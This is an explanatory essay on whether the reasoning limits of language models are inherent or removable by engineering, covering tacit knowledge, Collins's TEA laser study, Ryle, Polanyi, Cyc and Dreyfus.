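# Whether the limits of language-based AI reasoning are inherent or removable by engineering

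## The three objections and what would make a limit inherent

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then, usually, train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Chatbots and software agents that write code or send email run on such models. Because these systems work through language, critics question whether language can express everything that reasoning needs, and they raise three objections.

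One objection is that the systems hold only explicit knowledge, which its holder can state in words or symbols. A baker can write down a bread recipe, but at some point it will read "knead until the dough is ready", and the baker recognises readiness by touch. Philosophers call this kind of knowledge tacit. The computer scientist Peter Denning calls the difficulty of getting it into a machine the representation problem, and the sociologist Harry Collins argues that some of it belongs to whole communities.

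Critics also object that the systems lose context when they generalise from the cases they learned from to new ones. For example, a chatbot may give a traveller in Tokyo American advice on tipping if most of the restaurant advice in its training text came from the United States.

The remaining objection is that the systems give confident answers that nobody can audit. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites the American lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers relied on court decisions that a chatbot had made up. Auditing here can mean checking whether a decision exists, which anyone with a legal database can do, or finding out how the model came to produce it, which is much harder because an invented citation reads exactly like a real one.

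A limit is inherent if no engineering can remove it. Otherwise it is a defect that better data, a different design or other training may fix. Each objection can be right about present systems without settling whether the limit it describes is inherent.

### How a language model works

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. Large models have billions of them. The weights start out random. The training program feeds in a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for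 one in a hundred. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold what Lin calls a lossy, biased compression of the training data. To write, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Post-training then changes the same weights. Developers supply examples of good answers, or ask people to compare answers and reward the kind that people prefer. For some tasks, such as arithmetic, code with tests and formal proofs, a program can check the result instead of a person. The model makes many attempts, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the steps of the successful attempts more likely. This matters for all three objections because the reward comes from outside the training text and can favour methods that nobody wrote down. Developers increasingly seek improvements from post-training, according to heise's *AI Safety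 Report 2026*, an account of the International AI Safety Report.

Once a model is in use, its weights stay fixed. The only other information it can use is the text in its context window, which holds the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the user supplies. A product may also store information outside the model, such as a user profile, and copy parts of it into the window. Many models produce written reasoning, also called chain of thought, before they answer. This text enters the window too, so later steps can build on earlier ones.

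In tool use, the surrounding software treats certain outputs as commands, such as searching a database or running a program, and puts the results back into the window. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to public genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test, where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Results also depend on how people work with the model. In a 2024 trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 did only 2 percentage points better at diagnosis than colleagues with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone beat those colleagues by 16 points. When researchers had the clinician and the model assess each case separately and then gave the clinician a synthesis of the two assessments, accuracy rose to 82–85 per cent, against 75 per cent with conventional resources. An objection that is true of a model's weights can therefore be false of the system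 people use.

### Four levels at which a limit can lie

To call a limit inherent is to say very little until one adds what it is inherent in. There are four possibilities:

- A limit for any computer holds for every program on every machine. No engineering removes it.
- A limit for text alone holds for anything that learns only from text. Pictures, sensors or feedback from action may remove it.
- A limit of one architecture holds for networks built to a particular plan. A different plan may remove it.
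- A limit of present training holds for models as developers now train them. Other data or other rewards may remove it.

Critics often confuse different kinds of limits. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) attributes several constraints to the architecture of language models. One is the halting problem, which applies to every computer. Others are the computation needed to process long texts, which is specific to one architecture, and dependence on the training data, which developers can change. The paper also claims that a model trained to predict the next token can only interpolate between things it has read. But as Lin points out, the training objective does not determine what a finished system can do. AlphaEvolve, for example, pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator that scores each proposal. On 67 mathematical problems, it rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and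 improved on several.

Proofs about any computer go back to the 1930s, when Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A system that must answer yes or no to every such question will therefore sometimes be wrong. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks what changes if the system may also abstain by saying "I don't know". A system that always abstains never errs, so the issue becomes how many questions it can be sure to answer correctly. Take a consistent formal theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and suppose a program answers yes to every sentence the theory can prove, answers no to every sentence it can refute, and either answers or abstains on the rest. The set of sentences to which the program answers yes would contain every provable sentence and no refutable one, and a computer could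 decide whether a sentence belongs to the set by running the program. Logicians proved decades ago that no computer can decide any such set, so the program cannot exist.

A system that can abstain can therefore avoid the errors the theorem guarantees, but only by leaving some questions unanswered. The theorem is solid, but it applies equally to neural networks, hand-written rules and anything else that computes, so it is not an objection to language models in particular. Imamura says that the theorem gives no estimate of how often real systems err.

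*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls models that never hallucinate (present false statements as fact) "mathematically impossible". The proof takes a list of models and, for each one, chooses inputs on which it defines the correct answer as something other than the model's output. Such a task exists only because someone constructed it to make the listed models fail. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything hallucinates only if that answer counts as a false statement.

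At the level of text alone, Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, have a sharper result. They borrow an example from Wittgenstein, a builder who shouts "Slab!" and means "Bring me the stone slab". Let M be the meaning, U the utterance and C the context, and let H measure uncertainty, roughly as the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to settle a matter. Then

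H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

After someone hears the words, their remaining uncertainty about the meaning equals the uncertainty they would have even in context, plus a part, I, that only context can resolve. Cheng and Cotterell use this to derive an upper limit on how often any system can recover the meaning from the words alone, however much text it has learned from. If "Slab!" is equally likely to mean any of four things, the limit is one in four, though a workmate who can see the half-built wall may be right every time.

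The proof assumes a single message and a context that speaker and listener share. That context includes the earlier conversation, which a chatbot has in its context window. The ceiling is therefore lowest for isolated sentences, and a user can raise it by describing the building site. Cheng and Cotterell themselves note that the most capable models no longer learn from text alone, since post-training adds human judgements.

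A proof about one architecture shows how much can depend on an assumption. Most current models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. In its standard form, attention compares every token in the window with every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues proved in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* that, outside a range of small inputs where fast methods already work, no substantially faster method can guarantee even a rough approximation on all inputs. For example, when outputs lie between 0 and 1, answering one half every time is never off by more than a half, and no substantially faster method can guarantee a smaller error.

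But the proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a conjecture that solving certain logic puzzles takes nearly as long as trying every combination. Essentially all earlier bounds of this kind assume it too. A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic independently announced algorithms that refute SETH, as Chukhin (2026) recounts in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*. The refutation removes the support for the attention bound but does not show that the bound is false, since it does not by itself supply a fast method for computing attention. The bound may find other support, since Chukhin notes that at least one bound once derived from SETH also follows from a related conjecture that remains open. Even if the attention bound holds, it limits only speed on the worst inputs, and a model can still compute attention exactly by making all the comparisons.

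At the level of present training, Imamura cites a statistical lower bound on hallucination that Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024. The bound holds for calibrated language models, those whose probabilities match how often they are right, so it does not cover a model that training has made uncalibrated. Much of the other evidence at this level comes from the record of failures and repairs. A failure that persists across several generations of models suggests a cause deeper than a gap in the data, but only weakly if all the generations share an architecture and a style of training. Counting objects and reasoning about physical space may be such failures, since heise reports that models that can handle complex work still fail at them. A repair can be stronger evidence than a failure, because a single real success refutes the claim that models cannot do a task. But the success has to carry over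 to tasks that the developers did not train for, or they may only have taught the model the test. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* records that hallucinations have become less common, so the error rate is not fixed, though it may still have a minimum.

### McGilchrist's comparison with the left hemisphere

In *Boyle Lecture 2026*, part of a London series on science and religion, the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist (2026) connects the three objections through his account of the brain's two hemispheres. He begins with a bird that needs narrow attention to pick a familiar seed out of gravel and broad attention to notice predators or anything else that may turn up. He argues that evolution gave each kind of attention its own half of the brain. In his account, the left hemisphere grasps and uses things, and it sees the world as certain, fixed and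 made of parts that are "explicit, decontextualized, disembodied". The right hemisphere takes in wholes and understands what people leave unsaid.

McGilchrist thinks artificial intelligence resembles the brain's left hemisphere. In his view, it carries out known procedures quickly but cannot reach outside its own system to see its limitations. He describes the left hemisphere's thinking as explicit, decontextualized and certain, and these traits correspond to the objections about tacit knowledge, context and confident answers.

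He considers the limit inherent. He says that a simulation gets no nearer to being real however closely it resembles reality, just as an inch stretched to trillions of miles is no nearer to infinity. Brosnahan argues similarly in *ChatGPT-5 and the Limits of Machine Intelligence*, published on a website devoted to McGilchrist's work, that people model the mind with left-hemisphere tools, so even the most sophisticated models will "inevitably" share that hemisphere's limitations. The comparison with infinity holds only if the gap between simulated and real thinking never closes, which is the point at issue. For some tasks there is no gap, since a valid simulated proof is a proof.

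The lecture also doesn't measure any model. The neuroscientist Michael Spezio, in *The Boyle Lectures and the Brain*, complains that it leaves out pretraining, post-training and everything else about how present systems work, and that it defines intelligence by its Latin etymology. Campbell, in *Intelligence, Large Language Models, and the Left Hemisphere*, asked a chatbot about the comparison. The chatbot called it a decent analogy, especially the link between hallucination and the left hemisphere's habit of making up explanations, but only an analogy.

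The brain science is also disputed. Researchers agree that the hemispheres differ, but not on whether the differences amount to two ways of seeing the world. In most people, as *The Balance in the Head* summarises, the left leads in language and fine movement, and the right in recognising faces and in aspects of emotional and spatial processing. Corballis (2014) wrote in *Left Brain, Right Brain* that McGilchrist's earlier book, *The Master and His Emissary*, "goes far beyond the neurological facts". He cited an analysis of resting brains that found four uncorrelated dimensions of asymmetry, which is hard to reconcile with one overall style per hemisphere. *The Evolution of Lateralized Brain Circuits* also rejects the picture of an analytic left and a holistic right. Spezio disputes McGilchrist's claim that metaphor belongs to the right hemisphere. In one study of patients with brain damage,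 everyone with a selective difficulty with metaphor had an injury on the left. A pooled analysis of thirty imaging studies found five regions active in understanding metaphor, all on the left.

McGilchrist replies in *The laziness of the left hemisphere mindset* that critics ask what each hemisphere does when they should ask how it attends, and that his two main books cite some 8,000 sources. Fraser Watts, in a response published with Spezio's essay, thinks that the evidence from brain damage generally favours McGilchrist and that the metaphor study may call for refining the theory. *Hemispheric lateralization in reasoning* independently supports part of the theory. It describes a left hemisphere that reduces uncertainty, even if that means ignoring conflicting evidence, and a right hemisphere that rejects or refines explanations when new evidence counts against them.

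The essayist Matt Whiteley, whose piece McGilchrist reprints with approval, suggests that the argument would survive as an analogy even if the neuroscience were completely false. That may be so, but falling back on an analogy means giving up the claim that the limits are inevitable. Researchers can use the analogy to decide what to look for in a model, such as confident answers that ignore contrary evidence. They cannot use it to locate a fault at any of the four levels, because it contains no facts about how people build or train models.

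## Building a laser from written instructions: what tacit knowledge is

People who object that language models hold only explicit knowledge assume that written instructions leave something out. Some of the best evidence for this comes from laser physics. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, and physicists elsewhere tried to copy it. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill of building one spread. He interviewed scientists at the seven British laboratories he could find working on the laser, and later at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

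A gas laser gives more power at higher pressure, but the electric current that drives it then tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. The Canadians prevented this by using pulses too short for an arc to form and sending the current across the laser instead of along it. Their design was called the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, soon shortened to TEA laser. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. There was no doubt about whether a laser worked, because the beam was strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

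Nobody Collins spoke to for his 1974 study had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, though plenty had been written and several had tried. Apart from the Canadian inventors, every laboratory in the study that succeeded had learned from one with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between the two. One visit was often not enough. The teacher also had to have built a laser. Physicists twice told Collins of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

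Secrecy explains part of this. The universities saw one another as rivals, and one scientist admitted to telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But open laboratories also failed to pass on what mattered, because they did not know what it was. One gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to follow them very exactly. A laboratory that tried could not make the electrodes. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

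The best-known detail concerns a single lead. In a TEA laser a capacitor stores the charge for each pulse, and a lead carries it to the top electrode. A circuit diagram shows that the two connect but not how far apart they should be. The capacitor was big and heavy, so builders who had only the diagram naturally put it on the bench, and then they needed a long lead. Builders who had visited a working laser had seen a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. The difference mattered because of inductance, the tendency of a conductor to resist changes in current. If V is the voltage across the lead and L is its inductance, the current I grows at the rate

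dI/dt = V / L.

A longer lead has a higher inductance, so the current builds up more slowly, in a machine that depends on very short pulses.

Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, describes a builder, Bob Harrison, who already knew that the leads had to be short. His were short by his own standards, but the laser did not work. He eventually mounted the capacitors upside down above the bench, in a strong steel frame, so that their terminals were very near the electrode. Physicists later worked out that inductance was the crucial variable, and the instruction then specified a maximum lead length of 8 inches (20 centimetres).

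A language model trained in 1971 on every article about the TEA laser would have been no better off than the physicists who had read them, because the articles left out the right length of lead. Once somebody wrote that down, the problem disappeared. The laser's Canadian inventors had no working group to visit. They built it by trial and error, despite assurances that the principle could not possibly work, and Collins accepts that someone else could have reinvented it without reading about it. A machine able to build and test lasers might also have found the right length by trial and error.

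### Ryle's regress

The physicists who had read the articles knew many facts about the laser but did not know how to build one. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle had drawn this distinction, between knowing that and knowing how, in a lecture in 1945 and again in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He was attacking the view that to act intelligently is to consider a rule first and then put it into practice. He argued that this view leads to an infinite regress:

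1. Suppose that a person can do something intelligently only by first considering a rule for doing it.
2. Considering a rule is also something that people do intelligently or stupidly. They may pick the wrong rule, or misjudge how it applies.
3. So the person must first consider another rule, about how to choose and apply rules.
4. Considering that rule intelligently requires yet another, and so on without end.

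On this view nobody could ever begin to act. Since people do act intelligently, some intelligent action must start without a rule in mind, and Ryle concluded that knowing how is not a kind of knowing that. Lewis Carroll made a similar point about logic in a story. A tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but asks Achilles to write down, as a further premise, the rule that allows him to draw the conclusion. The tortoise then asks for the rule that allows him to apply that rule, and so on, so he never draws the conclusion. Collins mentions the story in his laser paper and adds that a pupil learning algebra could not work out how to use the letter x next from a list of every use anyone has made of it.

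Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that people also use their knowledge of facts without considering it first. Someone leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the doorknob opens the door, without thinking about it. If so, knowledge of facts does not start a regress, and the regress cannot show that knowing how is different from knowing facts. Their own account begins with grammar. To know where to park is to know, of some place, that it is a place to park. Similarly, they argue, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way, that it is a way for her to ride one. She could know that much by watching another cyclist, so they add that she must think of that way in a practical manner, roughly as something for her to do. Critics object that this condition brings back the skill that the account set out to explain.

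Neither side's account gives the objection to machines much support. On Stanley and Williamson's account, Hannah may be able to express the fact she knows only by saying "this way" and demonstrating, so it still could not be written in a manual. On Ryle's account, people escape the regress by training until they can act without consulting a rule. Computers escape it too. A processor carries out an instruction without looking up another instruction that tells it how, and a neural network computes its answer from weights, which are not rules that it reads. The regress shows that nothing, human or machine, can act on stated rules alone, but not that a machine has only stated rules.

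### What explicit knowledge rests on

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who held that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a face, which we can pick out among a million others without being able to say how. *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026) explains that Polanyi distinguished focal awareness, of what we attend to, from subsidiary awareness, of the particulars we rely on to attend to it. Someone who recognises a friend relies on the eyes, mouth and hairline but attends to the friend. If she attends to the hairline instead, it stops working as a clue to the face, and she now relies on other clues to see the hairline. For this reason, Polanyi thought nobody could finish listing the clues. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) takes up another of his examples, the pianist who falters when he attends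 to his fingers.

Polanyi went further and claimed that "all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge". A statement is useful only to someone who can understand and apply it, and nobody can get that ability entirely from further statements, for much the reason Ryle gave. When Harrison learned that the leads should be short, he understood the sentence but didn't know what people who built these lasers considered short. The figure of 8 inches helped because every physicist already knew how to use a ruler. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, thinks Polanyi made the point sound more mysterious than it is, and prefers to say that marks on paper mean nothing until someone interprets them.

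If Polanyi is right, a machine that consists only of statements cannot know anything, but a language model also has weights, which determine what it does with the text it receives. Lowney sees a strong likeness between tacit knowing and neural networks. These networks combine many inputs that mean little by themselves into one output, through intermediate layers whose functions programmers cannot directly read. Chuma and colleagues describe a commercial face-recognition system in which a network turns each face into numbers that nobody can interpret. They say the system "knows more than it can tell", but leave open whether it is a knower in Polanyi's sense. Still, machines can now recognise faces, which was Polanyi's own example of a skill that people cannot put into words.

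Polanyi also thought that research depends on tacit knowledge from the start. Plato's dialogue *Meno* asks how anyone can search for what they do not yet know, and Polanyi answered that to see a problem is already to have a tacit sense of its solution. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed. In Chuma and colleagues' summary, he replied that a searcher needs only a way to generate candidates, rules of thumb to guide the search, and a test for recognising a solution. The TEA laser fits this description well, since a smoking wall shows that the laser works and a builder can change one part after another. Chuma and colleagues respond that in modern systems that search this way, a trained network guides the search, and nobody has stated what it has learned about which candidates are promising. Their defence of tacit knowledge therefore places it inside a machine.

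### Collins's three kinds

In his 2010 book, Collins sorts tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, according to what stops people from stating it. He thinks most skills involve all three.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state but, for no deep reason, have not. They may be keeping it secret, they may not realise that the listener lacks it, or, as with the laser lead, nobody may have noticed that it matters. *Harry Collins in the New Scientist* (In the Space of Reasons, 2010) quotes an article in which Collins says that people could make any piece of this knowledge explicit but not all of it at once. An experiment has an indefinite number of details, so a teacher has to guess which ones the pupil is missing.

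*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes the same thing happening with measurements of sapphire. Physicists in Moscow had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, expressed as a quality factor, and reported values of up to 400 million. For about twenty years nobody outside Moscow got above roughly 50 million. A Glasgow group passed 100 million in 1999, after a Moscow physicist came to work in its laboratory for a second time. Some of what he knew was easy to state once someone had noticed it, such as hanging the crystal from fine Chinese silk thread instead of the steel piano wire the Glasgow group had used earlier. Tungsten wire gave even better results, but only if the experimenter polished it to a degree that nobody could describe.

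The philosopher Tim Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, doubts that the laser lead is a case of knowledge. The builders who copied a short lead did not know that its length mattered, so the successful design spread by copying rather than through knowledge. If he is right, the case is even less of a problem for machines, because a machine can copy a design without knowing why it works. But it can be hard to know what to copy. One British group built a laser that, as far as its members could see, exactly copied a working one, but it failed and they gave up.

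A machine that lacks relational tacit knowledge, then, is missing details it hasn't been given. People can supply them in writing or on film, and a machine that can run experiments may find them without help. There will always be more missing details, but human beginners face this problem too.

Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body and brain, and the standard example is riding a bicycle. Polanyi himself supplied a formula for keeping one upright. A rider who is out of balance by an angle α at speed v should steer into a curve whose radius r obeys

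r ∝ v² / α.

To stay upright at twice the speed, a cyclist should steer a curve four times as wide, and at twice the angle of lean, a curve half as wide. Nobody can work this out fast enough while losing balance. Collins pointed out in the New Scientist that a robot with much faster reactions might, and he concluded that this side of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". Thornton finds this odd, since what a robot can do does not change how a person knows how to ride. That is a fair criticism of Collins's argument as an account of human knowledge. But his point still holds for machines, because whether they face an inherent limit depends on whether a machine can do the task.

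Lowney disagrees with Collins, holding that bodily skill, too, resists complete explanation because whoever tries to list its clues will always miss some. But he thinks neural networks may model such skill, so he and Collins disagree about whether anyone could state it fully, not about whether a machine could acquire it. A language model with no body cannot practise balancing, whatever it has read, but a robot can. Engineers have trained robots in bodily skills that nobody had written out as rules.

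Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Collins's example is the rule "do not walk too close to others in the street". To follow it, a person has to know what counts as too close, which differs between a crowded pavement at noon and an empty one at night, and has to recognise which kind of situation they are in. Any rule for recognising the situation would itself need interpreting. Collins takes this regress from Wittgenstein, who argued that rules do not contain the rules for their own application. What counts as too close also changes as the society changes, so a complete list of acceptable distances would soon be out of date.

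A single activity can therefore be partly somatic and partly collective. Balancing on a bicycle is somatic, but riding one through traffic also depends on collective customs. In a passage quoted in Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, Collins notes that cyclists must make eye contact with drivers in just the right way, and that the customs differ between Amsterdam and Delhi. Collins also says that a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf can fall short and still be acceptable, because that standard is collective.

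Collins says that collective tacit knowledge cannot become explicit "as far as we can foresee", by which he means that no series of small steps from present science leads there. His book lists eight senses of "cannot", from logical impossibility down to "I cannot tell you because it's a secret". The sense that fits best here is technological impossibility. One of his examples is that people cannot talk to anyone more than a mile away, which was true until somebody invented a way to do it. Collins adds that he is not making a prophecy and that some genius may explain the social tomorrow. So even in the strongest part of his theory, he does not claim a limit that holds for every possible computer.

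But Collins expected the limit to show in practice. Lowney recalls him arguing that computers would never drive through traffic to a destination, because this takes social knowledge. Self-driving cars now do it. Commoncog attributes a narrower claim to him, that such a car will not adjust to a foreign country's driving customs as a human traveller does. The success of self-driving cars on familiar streets does not refute this narrower claim.

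### From "cannot be stated" to "cannot be acquired"

An argument for an inherent limit has to show that if nobody can state some knowledge, no machine can acquire it. This follows only if machines can acquire nothing except what people state to them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus relied on that premise. According to Lowney, he claimed that computers could never drive cars because driving depends on skills that nobody can turn into the instructions a computer requires. The premise is true of a program in which people write every rule, but not of a system that learns from examples. Lowney maintains that Dreyfus was not really wrong, because the skill may still be irreducible to rules. That defends Dreyfus's view of skill, but not his conclusion that computers could never drive cars.

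Grammar is a counterexample to the narrower premise that a language model can acquire only what its training text states. Collins wrote in 2001 that people speak their native language without knowing how they do it, and that such abilities pass from one person to another only through apprenticeship and unconscious emulation. Language models write grammatical sentences although nobody has given them a complete grammar. They learned from text that nearly always follows the grammar but rarely describes it. Either this training counts as emulation, in which case machines can emulate, or there is another way to acquire the ability.

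The critic therefore has to argue instead that text contains too little evidence of the knowledge for any learner to recover it. This was probably true of the laser lead in 1970. It is plausible for balance, since people who write about cycling record very little of what a rider's body senses and does from moment to moment. It is hard to say whether it is true of the distance to keep from strangers. Novels and advice columns contain many complaints about people who stood too close, but hardly anyone writes about encounters where everybody kept the right distance. Where the argument does hold, it shows a limit only on learning from text alone.

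To establish that tacit knowledge limits every possible computer, the critic would have to show that acquiring it takes something no machine could have. Collins proposes that collective tacit knowledge requires having a place in society. The critic would then have to explain what people get from living in a society that a machine could not get by observing people, interacting with them and being open to their correction. Collins does not claim to have an explanation. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) grant that neural networks come much closer to embedding themselves in human societies than earlier kinds of AI did. They say the networks mainly lack access to the conversations in which experts form their judgements.

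Collins holds that animals and machines can do things but that we should not speak of them as having knowledge, because they do not share our social and intentional life. On that usage, machines lack tacit knowledge by definition, and a machine could keep the right distance from every stranger it met and still not know how to do so. An objection to how machines reason must also predict mistakes, and Collins and Thorne have looked for such mistakes in language models.

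## Knowledge entered by hand and knowledge learned from examples: Cyc and robots

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write down a very large part of what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but have not. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to state common sense as logical statements that a computer could reason from. He worked on it until his death in 2023. The name comes from "encyclopedia", but Lenat wanted Cyc to contain what encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows it. The obituary *Douglas B. Lenat* gives as examples that nobody can be in two places at once and that people drinking coffee hold the open end of the cup up.

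*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff found commonsense facts to enter. They took random passages of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. For example, if a horse goes into a barn while "its head" is still wet, readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but they would take it to mean the barn if the wet thing were "its roof". The staff therefore had to enter that horses have heads and barns do not. Before entering a fact, they made it as general as they could while keeping it usually true, as in "animals have heads". A software tool then showed them any existing entry that seemed to contradict the new one.

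Each entry was a formula. "People love their children" became

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)),

where ∀ stands for "for every", ∧ for "and" and ⇒ for "implies". Lenat and Marcus show what a computer can do with such formulas. Someone sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? The description doesn't mention a smile, but six entries supply the connection:

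1. A person's daughter is one of their children.
2. People love their children.
3. Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
5. It makes people happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
6. People smile when something makes them happy.

The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines this assumption with the other statements, two at a time, until it derives a contradiction. The assumption must be false, so the person is smiling. Since each entry is only usually true, the result is a strong argument and not a proof. The program records every step and the source of each entry, so anyone can audit the answer. Of the three objections to language models, the one about auditing does not apply to Cyc.

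One general rule could replace a very large number of specific ones. Distinguishing each of 10,000 common kinds of living thing from every other, such as a moose from a mouse, would take on the order of (10⁴)², or 100 million, separate rules. The staff instead gave Cyc the biologists' classification and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one lies inside the other. Entering Cyc's knowledge by hand still took about 2,000 person-years. Counts of the entries range from 25 million to 30 million. Liu, in *Cyc*, gives the higher count and puts the cost at 200 million dollars.

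Cyc did find uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a search for insider dealing in which the system flagged two people because an old organisational chart placed them side by side, and people who sit next to each other know each other. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had found many correlations between mutations and diseases, most of them noise. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain a correlation, such as ten steps from a mutation to early osteoporosis. The chain also predicted intermediate effects, such as a slightly raised level of vitamin D, which the researchers could check in patients' records.

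But Lenat had expected that once Cyc held enough common sense it would learn the rest by reading, and that never happened. Lenat and Marcus admit that its knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, that it handled English worse than chatbots did, and that it was often too slow. A logic able to express "Ukraine hopes that the US believes that Putin plans to attack" makes general reasoning extremely slow, so the engineers wrote more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem. They kept a general theorem prover as a last resort until they noticed that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row. When they switched it off, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

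Liu concludes that there is still no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc and that the company's secrecy has made matters worse. Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it.

### Dreyfus and the regress of contexts

Hubert Dreyfus predicted trouble for such projects twenty years before Cyc began. In *Alchemy and AI* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the assumption that people can turn all knowledge into formal statements. Most AI researchers ridiculed him. They enjoyed it when he lost a chess game to a program, although he protested that he had never said a computer would not play chess.

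In *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Communications of the ACM, 2022), Peter Denning and John Arquilla summarise Dreyfus's argument that experts often follow no rule that anyone could write down, and that even when they can state their rules, they cannot state how they tell that a rule is relevant. Dreyfus developed a regress argument from this. For example, the rule that people show approval by standing up and cheering holds at football matches but not at lectures.

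1. To apply the rule, a program has to recognise which situation it is in.
2. Every situation has countless features, so the program has to pick out those that matter. Rows of people facing the same way will not do, because both events have them.
3. Which features matter depends on a wider context, such as why the people have come.
4. If the program uses a rule to recognise that wider context, this rule also applies only in some situations, and the program is back at the first step.

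The regress resembles Ryle's, but Ryle asked how anyone can begin to act, while Dreyfus asked how anyone can tell what is relevant. Dreyfus answered that people are already in a situation, where their goals, bodies and culture make some things stand out before they think about it, so they never start from a neutral list of features.

Cyc is a good test of the argument because Lenat took context seriously. The staff divided the entries among about 10,000 named contexts, each with its own assumptions, so that Cyc could list several Jedi in the *Star Wars* context but answer that there are none in the real-world context. Cyc then also needed rules about contexts, as Dreyfus's regress predicts. For example, if a statement is true in one context and implies a second statement in another, Cyc needs a rule to determine where the second statement holds.

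Cyc dealt with the regress by stopping early. It had a time limit for each question and general preferences, such as favouring the more specific of two arguments. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, then Fred from Vitoria probably speaks Basque. A program that stops early can still give an answer, so the regress does not prove that rule-based systems must fail. But it suggests why the work had no natural end, since every stopping point will be wrong in some situations and somebody then has to add an exception.

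The fourth step also holds only if the program uses a rule. People, by Dreyfus's own account, can respond to what is relevant without one, and the argument does not settle whether a machine could too.

### Denning's representation problem

Denning (2026), in *Turing's Mistake*, thinks that no machine can. His target is Alan Turing's assumption in 1950 that intelligence can exist without a body, and therefore in software. The publisher's summary, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five areas of tacit knowledge that he believes machine learning cannot reach: common sense, dealings with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. The argument runs as follows:

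1. A computer can work only on data and instructions in a physical form that it can recognise and process. They have to be encoded.
2. Tacit knowledge resists encoding. People cannot articulate it, and nobody knows what to measure in the body to find it.
3. Words have meaning only in a context. Each context rests on earlier conversations, which had contexts of their own, and the pattern is "endless and fractal".
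4. Therefore no computer will acquire human tacit knowledge or reach human-level intelligence.

Denning supports the second premise with Cyc and the example of a virtuoso violinist who cannot describe to a pupil how to play beautifully. If the argument works, it establishes a limit for any computer, the strongest of the four levels.

The first premise is true, but it uses "encode" in a wide sense. A photograph encodes a face that nobody has described, and a computer can process the photograph. The second premise needs a narrower sense, because the violinist's inability to put her skill into words does not rule out a physical record of it. Denning adds that we do not know what to measure in the body. That would make the argument valid only if a machine had to copy the body's own record of the skill, but it might instead build its own record by watching what the body does.

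Denning accepts that neural networks will have tacit knowledge. "Machines cannot read our tacit knowledge and we cannot read theirs," he writes. But this means tacit knowledge can be encoded in a machine, which leaves only the claim that machines' tacit knowledge will always differ from ours in ways that matter. That may be true, but it needs evidence about what machines get wrong, which the requirement that computers work on encoded data cannot provide.

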